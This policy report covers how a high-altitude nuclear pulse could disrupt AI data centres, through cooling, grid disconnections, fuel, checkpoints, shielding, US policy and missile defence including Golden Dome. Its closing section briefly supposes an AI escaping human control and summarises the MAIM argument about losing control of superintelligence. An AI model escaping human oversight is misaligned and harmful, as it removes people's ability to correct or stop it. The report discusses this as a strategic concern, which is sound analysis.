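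A cooling failure leaves the least time to react. Suppose 100 litres of water circulate through a rack that produces 100 kilowatts of heat. If the water keeps moving but the equipment that removes its heat stops, the water warms by about 1°C every four seconds, or 20°C in less than a minute and a half. If the pump stops too, the chips heat up even faster. The chips should slow down or switch themselves off before they are damaged. Faults are most likely in the cooling system's controllers, sensors and motor drives, which have long cables and are sometimes outdoors. Broadly similar industrial controllers failed in the tests described earlier.

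The accelerators are at the end of this path and, as argued earlier, seem more likely to crash than to burn out. A restart would probably fix most of the faults in the racks and some of those elsewhere, but it could take days. Staff have to restore power, cooling, network, storage and servers in roughly that order, and one failed controller can delay every later step. CISA advises setting up equipment to return to a usable state by itself after a reset, which would leave staff with less to reset by hand.

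### When data centres leave the grid together

Data centres already drop off the grid in large numbers after disturbances far smaller than a nuclear pulse. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line in the area of Virginia that the utility Dominion serves. According to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, automatic controls tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

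About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counts roughly 60 connections that each lost between 2 and 85 megawatts. The data centres' own protection had moved them to backup power, and the utility had not disconnected any of them.

Most would have come back within moments, because a UPS with batteries normally returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But many sites also had a control that counts dips. After a set number, typically three in a minute, it moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

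A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, which runs the grid in that part of the country, nearly 3,000 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected first. The sudden drop raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect. In all, PJM lost about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 per cent of its demand at the time. It restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the way data centres respond to voltage dips as the likely cause. According to a commentary in Power Magazine, the sites trip together because companies built many campuses to the same plan, with the same cautious settings.

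Backup power took over at dozens of sites at once in these events, which is mildly reassuring, but less so for a pulse. E1 could trip many lines within a second, and E3 could then distort and lower the voltage for minutes. Data centres across several states would probably try to switch to backup power, using transfer switches and generator controls that E1 had just hit. Their disconnection would disturb the grid further. In July 2026 PJM's operators had working communications and an otherwise healthy network to help them correct the imbalance, but after a pulse they might have neither.

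### Running without the grid

If the generators start, fuel limits how long the site can run. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts in total and its diesel generators burn 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour. In 48 hours it would use 4.8 million kilowatt-hours, which takes about 1.3 million litres of diesel. To keep running after that, it would need 27,000 litres an hour, or one 30,000-litre road tanker every 67 minutes.

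Diesel deliveries would be hard to arrange in a regional blackout. Fuel depots need electricity for their pumps, and hospitals and water companies would want the same diesel. CISA quotes a telecoms executive in Puerto Rico who said, after Hurricane Maria, that people were hijacking fuel trucks and stealing fuel from emergency generators. A government might well give AI training low priority for fuel.

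CISA's 2019 guidelines recommend 30 days of protected power and fuel for sites that can tolerate only minutes of interruption. Running 100 megawatts of diesel generation for that long would take 19.4 million litres of fuel, and a one-gigawatt site would need ten times as much. The recommendation makes sense for a telephone exchange or an emergency control room, but hardly for an AI campus.

Operators could make the fuel last longer by shutting down nearly all the accelerators. If they kept 5 megawatts for storage, networking, security and some cooling, the same 1.3 million litres would last 40 days. This would preserve the site and its data, but the data centre would do almost no AI work.

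Some developers who cannot get a grid connection quickly are building their own gas-fired plants, which take fuel from a pipeline and need no tanks. A site that runs entirely on its own gas plant has no long transmission line for E3 to act on, and a grid blackout would not directly cut its power. It could in principle run for as long as the pipeline supplies gas. CISA also notes that the gas itself, unlike a power cable, cannot act as an antenna.

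E1 is still a problem. Turbines and gas engines depend on sensors, valves and digital controls, joined by cables, and a fault in any of these can shut down the machine. A small isolated plant also handles sudden changes in demand less well than the grid does. If E1 crashed half the servers, demand would halve almost instantly, and the generators might speed up and trip before their controls could respond. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have been studying how the pulse could threaten power plants, and their results may eventually replace some of this guesswork with data.

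Gas generators also depend on the pipeline, where compressors push the gas along. Some of these compressors run on grid electricity, so CISA advises pipeline companies to use gas-powered ones. A site with both piped gas and a few days of diesel would be better off than a site with only one, provided its generators could burn both fuels or it had a separate set for each.

### What a sudden stop costs

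During training, the model's current state is held in the memory of thousands of accelerators and is lost if the power fails. To limit the loss, operators regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of everything they need to resume. It contains the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the running averages that the training method uses to adjust them, and the position reached in the data.

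Operators choose how often to save by balancing two kinds of waste. Let each save pause training for a time *δ*, let *τ* be the time between saves, and let *M* be the average time between interruptions. Saving wastes a fraction *δ*/*τ* of the time. An interruption destroys on average half an interval of work, which wastes another *τ*/(2*M*). The total is smallest when

*τ* = √(2*δM*)

If saving a checkpoint takes one minute and something interrupts the run every ten hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about 35 minutes. A sudden stop then loses 17 minutes of training on average and 35 at worst, which is trivial for a run that lasts weeks. Ordinary hardware faults routinely interrupt large runs in the same way. If the UPS works, its batteries may give the software time to save a last checkpoint.

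However, both the checkpoint and a place to use it have to survive. A common training method needs about 14 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model has a checkpoint of about 14 terabytes, which fits on a few drives. Sending it to another site over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes about 19 minutes, so distant copies are practical. But a single pulse can expose places thousands of kilometres apart, so a site in the next state may be no safer. A copy on another continent, or on unplugged drives in a metal cabinet, is more likely to survive.

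Errors that nobody notices are harder to deal with. Operators can use a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, to detect damage that occurred after the file was saved. It doesn't reveal wrong numbers that a disrupted accelerator had already written into the file. Keeping several older checkpoints lets operators go back to one from before the pulse.

Checkpoints protect only the work already done. The work a site misses while it is down is potentially a much bigger loss. If the outage lasts three months, it makes little difference whether the site also lost 17 or 35 minutes of earlier work.

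### How to shield a data centre

The most thorough protection is a closed metal box around the equipment. The American military standard, *MIL-STD-188-125-1, High-Altitude EMP Protection for Fixed Ground-Based Facilities*, covers data processing centres, whether new or converted. It generally requires 80 dB of shielding, which reduces a peak of 50,000 volts per metre outside to 5 volts per metre inside. For comparison, CISA's 2022 guide recommends buying electronics that tolerate at least 3 volts per metre, the level set by an ordinary commercial standard.

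Builders usually reach 80 dB with welded steel sheets 3 to 6 millimetres thick on the walls, floor and ceiling. Operators can use standard commercial computers inside this enclosure and replace them whenever they like. This suits AI data centres, which may replace their accelerators several times during the life of the building.

Every opening in the box needs its own protection. NAVFAC's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026), an American military construction specification, requires a filter and a surge arrester on each electrical cable. The arrester diverts the large surge, and the filter removes the remaining high frequencies. Metal-free optical fibre needs no filter, but it must still pass through a narrow metal tube.

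Air and water pass through metal tubes as well. A tube blocks radio waves that are too long to fit inside it. For a tube of width *d* metres, full of air, CISA's 2019 guidelines give the frequency below which waves die away as roughly

*f* = 1.5 × 10⁸/*d* hertz

A tube 10 centimetres wide blocks waves below 1.5 gigahertz, well above the frequencies that matter most in E1. It should be at least five times as long as it is wide, or half a metre. Builders can pack many such tubes side by side to make a large vent. If the same tube is filled with water, it blocks only waves below about 170 megahertz, because radio waves travel about nine times more slowly in water. A wide coolant pipe may therefore have to split into narrower tubes where it goes through the shield.

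An AI data centre is hard to enclose in a steel shield, mainly because so much power goes in and so much heat comes out. At 480 volts, a common supply voltage in American data centres, 100 megawatts is about 120,000 amperes, all of which would have to pass through filters. One alternative is to put a motor outside the shield and a generator inside, joined by a shaft that does not conduct electricity, so that no power cable crosses the shield. This works well for a small command post, but a large AI site would need a great many motor-generator pairs. The equipment that releases heat to the outside air cannot go inside the shield and needs separate protection.

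Another approach CISA mentions is to link many small shielded boxes with optical fibre. This might suit AI data centres better, since their equipment already comes in metal racks and much of their network is optical. Each rack would still need filters on its power supply and coolant openings treated to keep out the pulse.

Shields also deteriorate as door seals wear out, welds corrode and, eventually, someone drills a hole for a new cable. The military standard requires tests when the shield is finished and inspections throughout its life. NAVFAC suggests that on complex projects the contractor first build a trial room, 2.4 metres in each direction, to practise the welding and testing.

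Spare parts are the cheapest protection. CISA's 2022 guide notes that storing spares can cost much less than protecting the equipment in use. Spares are very likely to survive if they are kept unplugged, away from long cables and inside a shielded room. The best parts to stock are network switches, power supplies, relays, and the controllers for cooling and generators. They cost much less than an accelerator and are more likely to fail, and the failure of any one of them can leave a whole hall of accelerators idle.

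### Standards, costs and protected sites

CISA's 2019 guidelines set out four levels of protection, based on how long an interruption the owner can accept. The third level draws on civil standards from the IEC, and the fourth draws on the military standard.

| Level | Acceptable outage | Main protection | Backup power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Longer than hours | Lightning-rated surge protectors, unplugged spares | 1 week |
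| 2 | Hours | Pulse-rated surge protectors, double-conversion UPS, optical fibre | Protected from surges on the grid |
| 3 | Minutes | At least 30 dB of shielding | 30 days, protected |
| 4 | Seconds | At least 80 dB of shielding | More than 30 days, to military standards |

The levels describe how long a service can be down. An AI training site can tolerate hours of interruption, which seems to put it at level 2. However, an AI company may care more about whether its chips survive. For an owner with billions of dollars of accelerators in one building, some level 3 protections could be worthwhile even if a day's outage would do no great harm.

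According to CISA's guidelines, level 3 protection costs far less than 1 per cent of the system's cost at many sites, and level 4 costs 1 to 5 per cent if designers include it from the start. For a $25 billion facility, the estimate quoted earlier, level 4 protection would therefore cost $250 million to $1.25 billion. Interference Technology, a trade publication, quotes a specialist who expects protection to add 5 to 8 per cent to the cost of a new building. This may be closer to CISA's figures than it looks, because the building can cost much less than the computers in it.

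Adding protection later costs ten times as much as designing it in, according to George Baker, who led the American military's work on protection standards and is quoted in CISA's 2022 guide. Baker also wrote the first version of the 2019 guidelines, so the low figure for new sites and the high one for existing sites come largely from the same expert, who has long argued for protection. Nobody appears to have published a costed design for a large AI data centre, and the cooling and power problems described above could raise the cost.

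CISA's advice has also changed. The 2019 guidelines recommend shielded racks, rooms or buildings at level 3. According to the 2022 guide, shielding rooms or buildings is not cost-effective for most sites at levels 1 to 3. It favours cheaper measures, such as surge protectors, buried or shielded cables, and good earthing. This makes sense if most damage comes through cables, as CISA expects.

Whether a full shield is worth buying depends on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows. Suppose the shield costs $250 million and would prevent $5 billion of losses. It would pay for itself if the chance of a damaging pulse during the life of the site is above 5 per cent. Cheaper measures that cost $10 million and prevent half the loss would pay for themselves if the chance is above 0.4 per cent. Many owners could reasonably buy the cheaper measures but not the full shield.

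A few data centres are protected. An undated paper by ABB mentions about 50 in the United States, such as those of large financial companies. Colocation America, a hosting company, describes a protected site of 2,000 square feet in Pennsylvania, about a fiftieth of the size of an average data centre. Network Computing's *Beware The Electro-Magnetic Data Center Threat* reports that EMP GRID Services built it for a large insurance company. The operator Lifeline Data Centers decided to shield a site in Indiana after the project had begun, which added a year to construction. A delay that long could deter an AI company more than the price of shielding.

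None of these is a large AI training site. Tutor and Beaver of the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, say it is unclear how many data centres are protected, but they cite reports that most are not.

### What American policy requires

American policy on the pulse consists mostly of instructions to government departments and advice to everyone else. Executive Order 13865, which President Trump signed in March 2019, put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of coordinating national resilience to the pulse. HDIAC's *EMP Hardening of Critical Infrastructure* lists the order's five areas of work: identifying the infrastructure at greatest risk, understanding the effects, evaluating protection, strengthening infrastructure, and improving the response. According to CISA, Congress wrote the order's main elements into the defence act for 2020.

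The order does not require anything of private data centre owners, and CISA's guidelines are voluntary. The government has paid to protect particular services that it wanted to survive. Nextgov's *DHS Report Offers Electromagnetic Pulse Protection Measures for Critical Infrastructure* (2022) describes 77 private radio stations with protected shelters and generators, which would let the president address the public in an emergency.

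The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act, part of the defence act for 2024, requires the government's own data centres to be protected against power failures, intruders, natural disasters and breaches of information security. It does not mention nuclear electromagnetic pulse, though it lets officials add other requirements. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should Stop Researching Data Center Threats and Start Protecting Them* urged Congress to amend the act to cover the pulse.

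Private AI data centres are harder to regulate because they do not officially count as a critical infrastructure sector. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) points out that no federal agency is therefore responsible for analysing new risks to them or leading the response to an attack. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, but the standards for them had not been published by June 2026.

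In May 2026, members of the US House introduced the Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act, which would require a strategy for defending data centres. It went to committee the same day, according to Congress Docket, a site that tracks legislation. A Senate bill would make data centres use power separate from the grid (Davidson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would force data centers to find own power sources*). It is meant to protect other customers from higher electricity bills, but it would also make the sites less dependent on the grid after a pulse.

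The closest thing to a binding rule concerns the mass disconnections. On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event in Virginia, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centres and similar users, with the first set due by 31 December 2026. PJM expects the requirements on staying connected through voltage dips to follow in 2027.

These standards are meant to protect the grid from data centres, and the order, as PJM describes it, does not address a nuclear pulse. No other rule from 2025 or 2026 appears to require a private AI data centre to protect itself against one. If the coming standards keep data centres connected through brief dips, the grid is more likely to keep working after E1. But the same settings could leave the data centres' power equipment connected to a badly distorted supply during E3, unless the standards account for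 that distortion.

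## Can a warhead be intercepted before it detonates?

Existing defences might stop a single warhead from a small nuclear power, but nobody has shown that they would in a real attack. They could not stop a large attack by Russia or China. A warhead that detonates in space is also harder to stop than one falling on a city, because it goes off before the defences nearest the target can fire.

### The three phases of flight

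An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that can carry a warhead more than 5,500 kilometres. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could defend itself against North Korean missiles, puts the flight from North Korea to Boston at about 40 minutes. An ICBM's flight has three phases, and each needs a different kind of defence.

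| Phase | Length | What happens | American defences in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 3–5 minutes | The rocket engines burn | None |
| Midcourse | 20–30 minutes | The warhead coasts through space | Interceptors in Alaska and California |
| Terminal | Less than a minute | The warhead falls through the atmosphere | None built for ICBMs, though several exist for shorter-range missiles |

A missile in its boost phase is easy to detect because its exhaust is bright, and a single hit can stop all its warheads, but there is little time to reach it. An interceptor fired from land, sea or air must typically be launched within about 500 kilometres of the intercept point, less than a minute after sensors detect the missile. To protect all of the United States from North Korean missiles, land-based interceptors would have to be in China or Russia.

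The midcourse phase is long enough for more than one interception attempt. But space has no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so the warhead travels alongside the spent rocket stage, scraps of insulation and other debris. The defence has to work out which object is the warhead. In 2012 the US National Academies called this the most formidable challenge for any midcourse system.

In the terminal phase, the atmosphere strips away the lighter objects. Very little time remains, so interceptors must be close to what they protect, and each battery covers at most a city or a military base. The US Army's THAAD system intercepts shorter-range missiles in this phase. The US Missile Defense Agency has proposed upgrading it to intercept ICBM warheads, which are much faster.

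### Why an explosion in space is harder to prevent

A warhead aimed at a city has to re-enter the atmosphere, but one meant to produce a pulse can detonate while it is still in space. It then has no terminal phase, so THAAD and similar systems never engage it.

In 2020 the Missile Defense Agency proposed three layers of defence for the United States, with THAAD as the last. If each layer stopped half the warheads that reached it, one in eight would get through, and losing THAAD would double that to one in four.

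The remaining layers also have less time. A midcourse interceptor flies towards the point where it is predicted to meet the warhead, and it arrives too late if the warhead detonates before then. The defenders probably could not tell from the warhead's path whether it would detonate in space, so they would have to aim for an early interception every time, leaving less time to identify the warhead or fire again after a miss.

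Intercepting only some of the warheads helps less against a pulse attack than against an attack on cities. If ten warheads are heading for ten cities, stopping nine saves nine cities. A pulse covers such a wide area that one warhead getting through could still affect many of the places the defence was trying to protect.

Local defences could not stop a warhead hundreds of kilometres away in space, so a data centre's owner would have to rely on a national system or an ally's. Guns and short-range missiles might have protected the sites in the Gulf and Ukraine from drones.

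### The American midcourse system

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is the only system the United States has deployed to protect its mainland from ICBMs. It has 44 interceptors, 40 at Fort Greely in Alaska and four at Vandenberg in California, according to the American Physical Society. Each interceptor costs about $70 million, and the society expects the whole system to cost around $90 billion.

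Satellites detect the heat of a launch within about a minute. Radars then track the missile, and computers predict its path. An interceptor takes off and releases a 1.4-metre "kill vehicle", which has no explosive and destroys the warhead by crashing into it. The kill vehicle finds the warhead with an infrared sensor and steers with small thrusters.

The warhead is about a metre long, and the kill vehicle's sensor first detects it as a point of light about a minute before impact. If they are closing at 10 kilometres a second, they are then 600 kilometres apart. The sensor cannot make out the warhead's shape until the last few seconds.

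Between 1999 and the publication of the society's study, the system hit its target in 11 of 20 interception tests, or 55 per cent. The tests were easier than a real attack in several ways:

- The crews knew in advance when the target would be launched.
- In every successful test, the organisers had chosen a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark background.
- Only two tests used a target with the range of an ICBM.
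- The system has never faced several missiles at once, and only one test fired more than one interceptor at a target.

Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, which helps explain why there have been so few. The US Navy, by contrast, tests its Trident II missile about five times a year.

The Pentagon's testing office is more positive. It concluded in 2024 that the system, when using all its planned sensors and controls, has demonstrated that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The American Physical Society accepts that the system may provide some protection against the simplest attacks, but does not expect it to be reliable against more demanding ones during the next 15 years.

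A new model, the Next Generation Interceptor, will carry several kill vehicles instead of one. The Pentagon plans to deploy 21, which would bring the total to 65 interceptors if the existing ones stay in service. The society's study gave 2028 as the expected date for the first new one. Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, reports that motor problems had delayed the programme by 18 months.

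### What a 55 per cent success rate means

If the defence fires four interceptors at one warhead, and each independently has a 55 per cent chance of success, the probability that all four miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent. The chance of stopping the warhead is therefore about 96 per cent.

If there are ten warheads and the defence has a 0.959 chance of stopping each one, the chance that it stops them all is 0.959¹⁰, or about 66 per cent.

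| Warheads | Interceptors fired | Chance of stopping every warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96% |
| 2 | 8 | 92% |
| 5 | 20 | 81% |
| 10 | 40 | 66% |

The society says that operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be the warhead. At four each, ten warheads would use up 40 of the 44 interceptors, and a few pieces of debris that looked like warheads could use up the stock just as quickly.

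These percentages are probably too high, mainly because the test conditions were so favourable. If the success rate in a real attack were 40 per cent, four shots would stop a single warhead about 87 per cent of the time, and the chance of stopping all ten would fall to 25 per cent. Even under test conditions, the true rate is uncertain, because 11 hits in 20 attempts are statistically compatible with any rate from about 34 to 74 per cent. The tests also covered several types of kill vehicle with different records, so the 55 per cent average may not describe any one of them.

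The assumption that interceptors fail independently is also doubtful. Four interceptors with the same design flaw may all fail, and if the radars pick out the wrong object, all four may head for it.

If there is a 20 per cent chance that a shared fault makes every interceptor miss, each interceptor must succeed about 69 per cent of the time without that fault to keep the average at 55 per cent. Four shots then stop a single warhead only 79 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent if the shots were independent, and firing more interceptors cannot raise the figure above 80 per cent. Shared faults do not always reduce the chance of stopping all ten warheads, because successes also tend to occur together. In this example that chance is 73 per cent, slightly higher than with independent shots. But for an attack with one or two warheads, assuming independence makes the defence look much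 better than it is.

The defence could save interceptors by firing one, checking the result and firing again only after a miss. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success, this would use an average of 1.7 per warhead, with a limit of four attempts, instead of four. The American system has never been tested this way and may not be able to confirm reliably that it has destroyed a warhead. Checking also takes time, and the defence has especially little of it if the warhead is going to detonate in space.

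### Interceptors in orbit

The American Physical Society also looked at satellite-based interceptors, which could attack a missile during its boost phase without a base near the launch site. But satellites in low orbit move relative to the ground, so the defender needs hundreds spread around the planet to have one in the right place at any moment.

The society calculated how many interceptors it would take to have one within reach of each North Korean missile. A liquid-fuelled missile burns for nearly five minutes, but a newer solid-fuelled one burns for a little under three, so an interceptor has much less time to reach it.

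| Missiles launched together | Interceptors if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuelled | 400 | 500 |
| 10 liquid-fuelled | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuelled | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuelled | 16,000 | 36,000 |

All these figures assume that every interceptor works and that the system does not protect Alaska or the most northerly cities. The right-hand column is more realistic, because few governments would want a computer to fire interceptors over China or Russia before anyone had checked that the launch was a real attack.

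A hit during the boost phase might also leave the warhead intact. The warhead would then fall short of its target but could still detonate, perhaps over a country not involved in the conflict.

The society concludes overall that American defences against ICBMs have low capability, and probably still will in 15 years, even against North Korea. It did not assess defences against Russia or China. It asked whether a defence could prevent death and destruction from a strike on the United States, not whether it could prevent a pulse, but its findings on the boost and midcourse phases apply to both. The outlook for stopping a pulse is, if anything, worse, because the warhead detonates before it can be intercepted in the terminal phase.

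The Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the first edition of the study, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). Much of the evidence about the system's performance is secret, so the agency may know things the physicists do not. But the published test record does not support strong confidence in the system.

### Golden Dome

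In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The programme is now called Golden Dome. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and be working before the end of his term, as Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle* reports.

The plan's initial aims have since become more modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it would prioritise defending against a surprise strike on the country's leaders and an attack by a "rogue nation". The first stage, due in 2028, will mostly connect existing defences. The second, due in 2035, will rely on new technology such as directed-energy weapons.

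By late 2026 most of the progress was on the ground. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large-scale tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. Twelve companies competing to build space interceptors passed a first round of ground tests in the summer. Flight tests are due to start in 2027, when the companies must show they can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. In November a Pentagon official gave summer 2028 as the target for an initial working system, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

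Estimates of the cost differ enormously:

| Source | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| General Guetlein, March 2026 | $185 billion | 10 years |
| Congressional Budget Office, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | 20 years |
| American Enterprise Institute | $3.6 trillion | 20 years |

The last figure comes from a conservative think tank and appears in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates costs for Congress. Even per year, its figure of about $60 billion is more than three times Guetlein's $18.5 billion.

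The two estimates differ partly because they are for different systems. The CBO did not have the Pentagon's plans, so it designed a system to match the president's order. Guetlein says that outside estimates are based on a misunderstanding of the real design, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon refused the CBO's requests for briefings.

Space interceptors account for about 60 per cent of the CBO's total cost estimate. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the CBO's design has 7,800 of them, enough to fire twice at each of ten missiles launched together. About one in 390 would therefore be in the right place to fire, close to the American Physical Society's figure of one in 400 for a liquid-fuelled missile. Drag from the thin air at that height would bring each satellite down after about five years, so the United States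 would have to launch roughly 30,000 over two decades.

Cheaper rockets would not reduce the cost of the space layer much. The CBO already assumed a launch price below today's, and launches still made up less than 5 per cent of that cost.

Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. The Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion for 2027 through a special budget bill that the Senate's majority leader thought unlikely to pass. In August, Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made it a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In November, senators proposed $9.4 billion on top of a basic budget of about $400 million, and asked for an independent estimate of the full cost. The programme's deputy director said that money from 2026 was keeping the work on course.

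*Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026), by two leaders of the American Physical Society's study, sees no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. It also casts doubt on stopping a limited one. A single missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads, and a limited strike by Russia or China might have 60, which would require 240 interceptors at four per warhead.

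### Could Golden Dome stop a pulse attack?

Supporters of Golden Dome argue that even an imperfect defence is valuable. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* says that missile defence deters attacks, protects infrastructure and gives leaders time and options in a crisis. The Biden administration made a similar argument in its 2022 review of missile defence. It wanted to deny adversaries the ability to carry out small nuclear attacks or demonstrations meant to coerce the United States.

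This case applies fairly well to a pulse from a state with few missiles. A single explosion high above the country is the sort of limited attack that the 2022 review addressed, and the first stage of Golden Dome is meant to defend against "rogue" states. A space interceptor would hit the missile in the first few minutes of flight, so it would work equally well whether the warhead was going to detonate in space or over a city. All the other proposed defences would be less effective against a warhead set to detonate in space.

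Adding a layer of interceptors can make a large difference against a single missile. Suppose two space interceptors each have an even chance of hitting it, and four ground-based ones then fire at the warhead with the 55 per cent success rate from the tests. The chance that the warhead gets past both layers is 0.25 × 0.041, or about 1 per cent. An attacker with one or two missiles might not want to start a nuclear war at those odds.

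There is some evidence that the technology can improve. In November 2020 an American ship near Hawaii destroyed a target with the range of an ICBM, using an existing interceptor from the Navy's Aegis system that was designed for shorter-range missiles. However, the conditions were highly favourable, and the ship had to move to a better position first. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, acknowledged in 2025 that space interceptors faced many technical challenges but was "pretty convinced" that American industry could solve them.

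The 1 per cent figure, however, depends on a space layer that does not exist and on the two layers failing independently. North Korea already has solid-fuelled missiles, which would make the first layer much more expensive. The CBO thinks its $1.2 trillion system would be far more capable than today's defences, but that Russia or China could still overwhelm it with their current nuclear forces. Golden Dome might therefore eventually offer real protection against a pulse from North Korea, but it is much less likely to stop one from America's main rivals in AI.

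### A nuclear weapon already in orbit

Missile defences are designed for attacks that begin with a launch, but an attack using a nuclear weapon already in orbit on a satellite would not begin with one.

American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites but had not deployed it. Russia denied this. *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, from the American think tank CSIS, goes further and describes a satellite already in orbit that could use a nuclear weapon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which Russia has joined, bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

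Such a weapon would mainly be meant to destroy satellites. CSIS estimates that the radiation from one explosion could directly affect up to 20 per cent of satellites in low orbit. Electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field would go on damaging others, possibly for years, so a new satellite built to last two years might survive only a couple of months. A weapon designed for this might also produce a pulse on the ground, though not necessarily a strong one.

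If a government detonated a weapon already in orbit, there would be no exhaust plume for warning satellites to detect, no boost phase, no half-hour of coasting towards a target, and perhaps no warning at all. The American midcourse system is designed to detect missiles on northerly paths from countries such as North Korea, so it was not built to counter a weapon detonated from orbit.

The United States can already shoot down a satellite. In 2008 the US Navy used an Aegis interceptor to destroy a failed American spy satellite. Satellites follow predictable paths for months, and the space interceptors planned for Golden Dome could probably reach many of them. The difficulty is that the United States would have to attack another country's satellite before the satellite had done anything, probably without proof that it carried a bomb, and would risk starting the conflict it wanted to avoid. Inspection,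 diplomacy and the threat of retaliation therefore matter more than interceptors against a bomb in orbit.

A fractional orbital system puts a warhead into orbit and brings it down before it has gone all the way round the Earth. Peters (2025), in *A Missile Defense Review for the United States*, says that China and Russia are exploring nuclear weapons of this kind. Satellites could detect the launch, so an attack of this kind would be more like an ordinary missile attack than one using a bomb already in orbit would be.

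### China and other states with large AI projects

China has announced several successful interceptions in space by ground-launched missiles since 2010. It has not disclosed how many interceptors it has deployed or how many of its tests have failed, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate to compare with the American 55 per cent.

In late October 2026, a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 apparently fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to AsiaOne's *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on three unnamed people. It is the first publicly known test of its kind, and nobody has said publicly whether the projectile hit. Trevithick (2026), in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, adds that the satellite's path lined up with a reported missile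 test on 31 October, though the link is unconfirmed.

Even if the projectile hit its target, China, like the United States, would need a very large number of interceptors. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, told Reuters that covering the whole planet would take "thousands and thousands of interceptors". China's launch sites, factories and money could eventually make that possible, but one satellite the size of a large car does not protect Chinese data centres today. China would also have to stop American missiles, which far outnumber North Korea's.

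Russia has defended Moscow with interceptors since Soviet times. The system covers the capital and the area around it, where much of the country's computing is, but it was never meant to protect the whole country. India has tested interceptors inside and above the atmosphere but does not yet have a proven national missile defence.

Most other countries with large AI projects rely on defences, often American, against shorter-range missiles. The UAE has THAAD, Saudi Arabia has Patriot, and Japan has ships with the Aegis system. Romania and Poland host Aegis interceptors on land. Aegis works above the atmosphere, so it has some chance against a warhead that never re-enters. Patriot cannot reach that high, and THAAD reaches only just above the atmosphere. A Gulf state could therefore have quite good protection against missiles aimed at its data centres but almost none against a pulse.

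These countries also have less time, since a missile from a neighbour may arrive in around ten minutes rather than 40. But their defences have been used in war, unlike the American midcourse system. When Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, roughly half failed on their own. The American Physical Society estimates that Israel and the United States stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. Iran had given advance warning, which let several countries prepare. In 2017, Saudi Arabia fired five Patriot interceptors at a single missile from Yemen, but the warhead still reached Riyadh's airport.

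## Why would anyone use such an attack against AI, and what would follow?

A government might consider using a pulse against AI if it feared that a rival was about to build an AI that would let it dominate every other country, or that an AI had already escaped human control. Researchers who have studied these cases treat a pulse as a last resort, if they mention it at all.

### A rival's superintelligence

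Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), is the best-known argument that states will sabotage one another's AI projects. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons nobody could match, perhaps even a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. If the country lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not its owner could control the AI, and whatever the owner promises.

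The danger is greatest during an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do all the research needed to design the next AI systems. If this made progress ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

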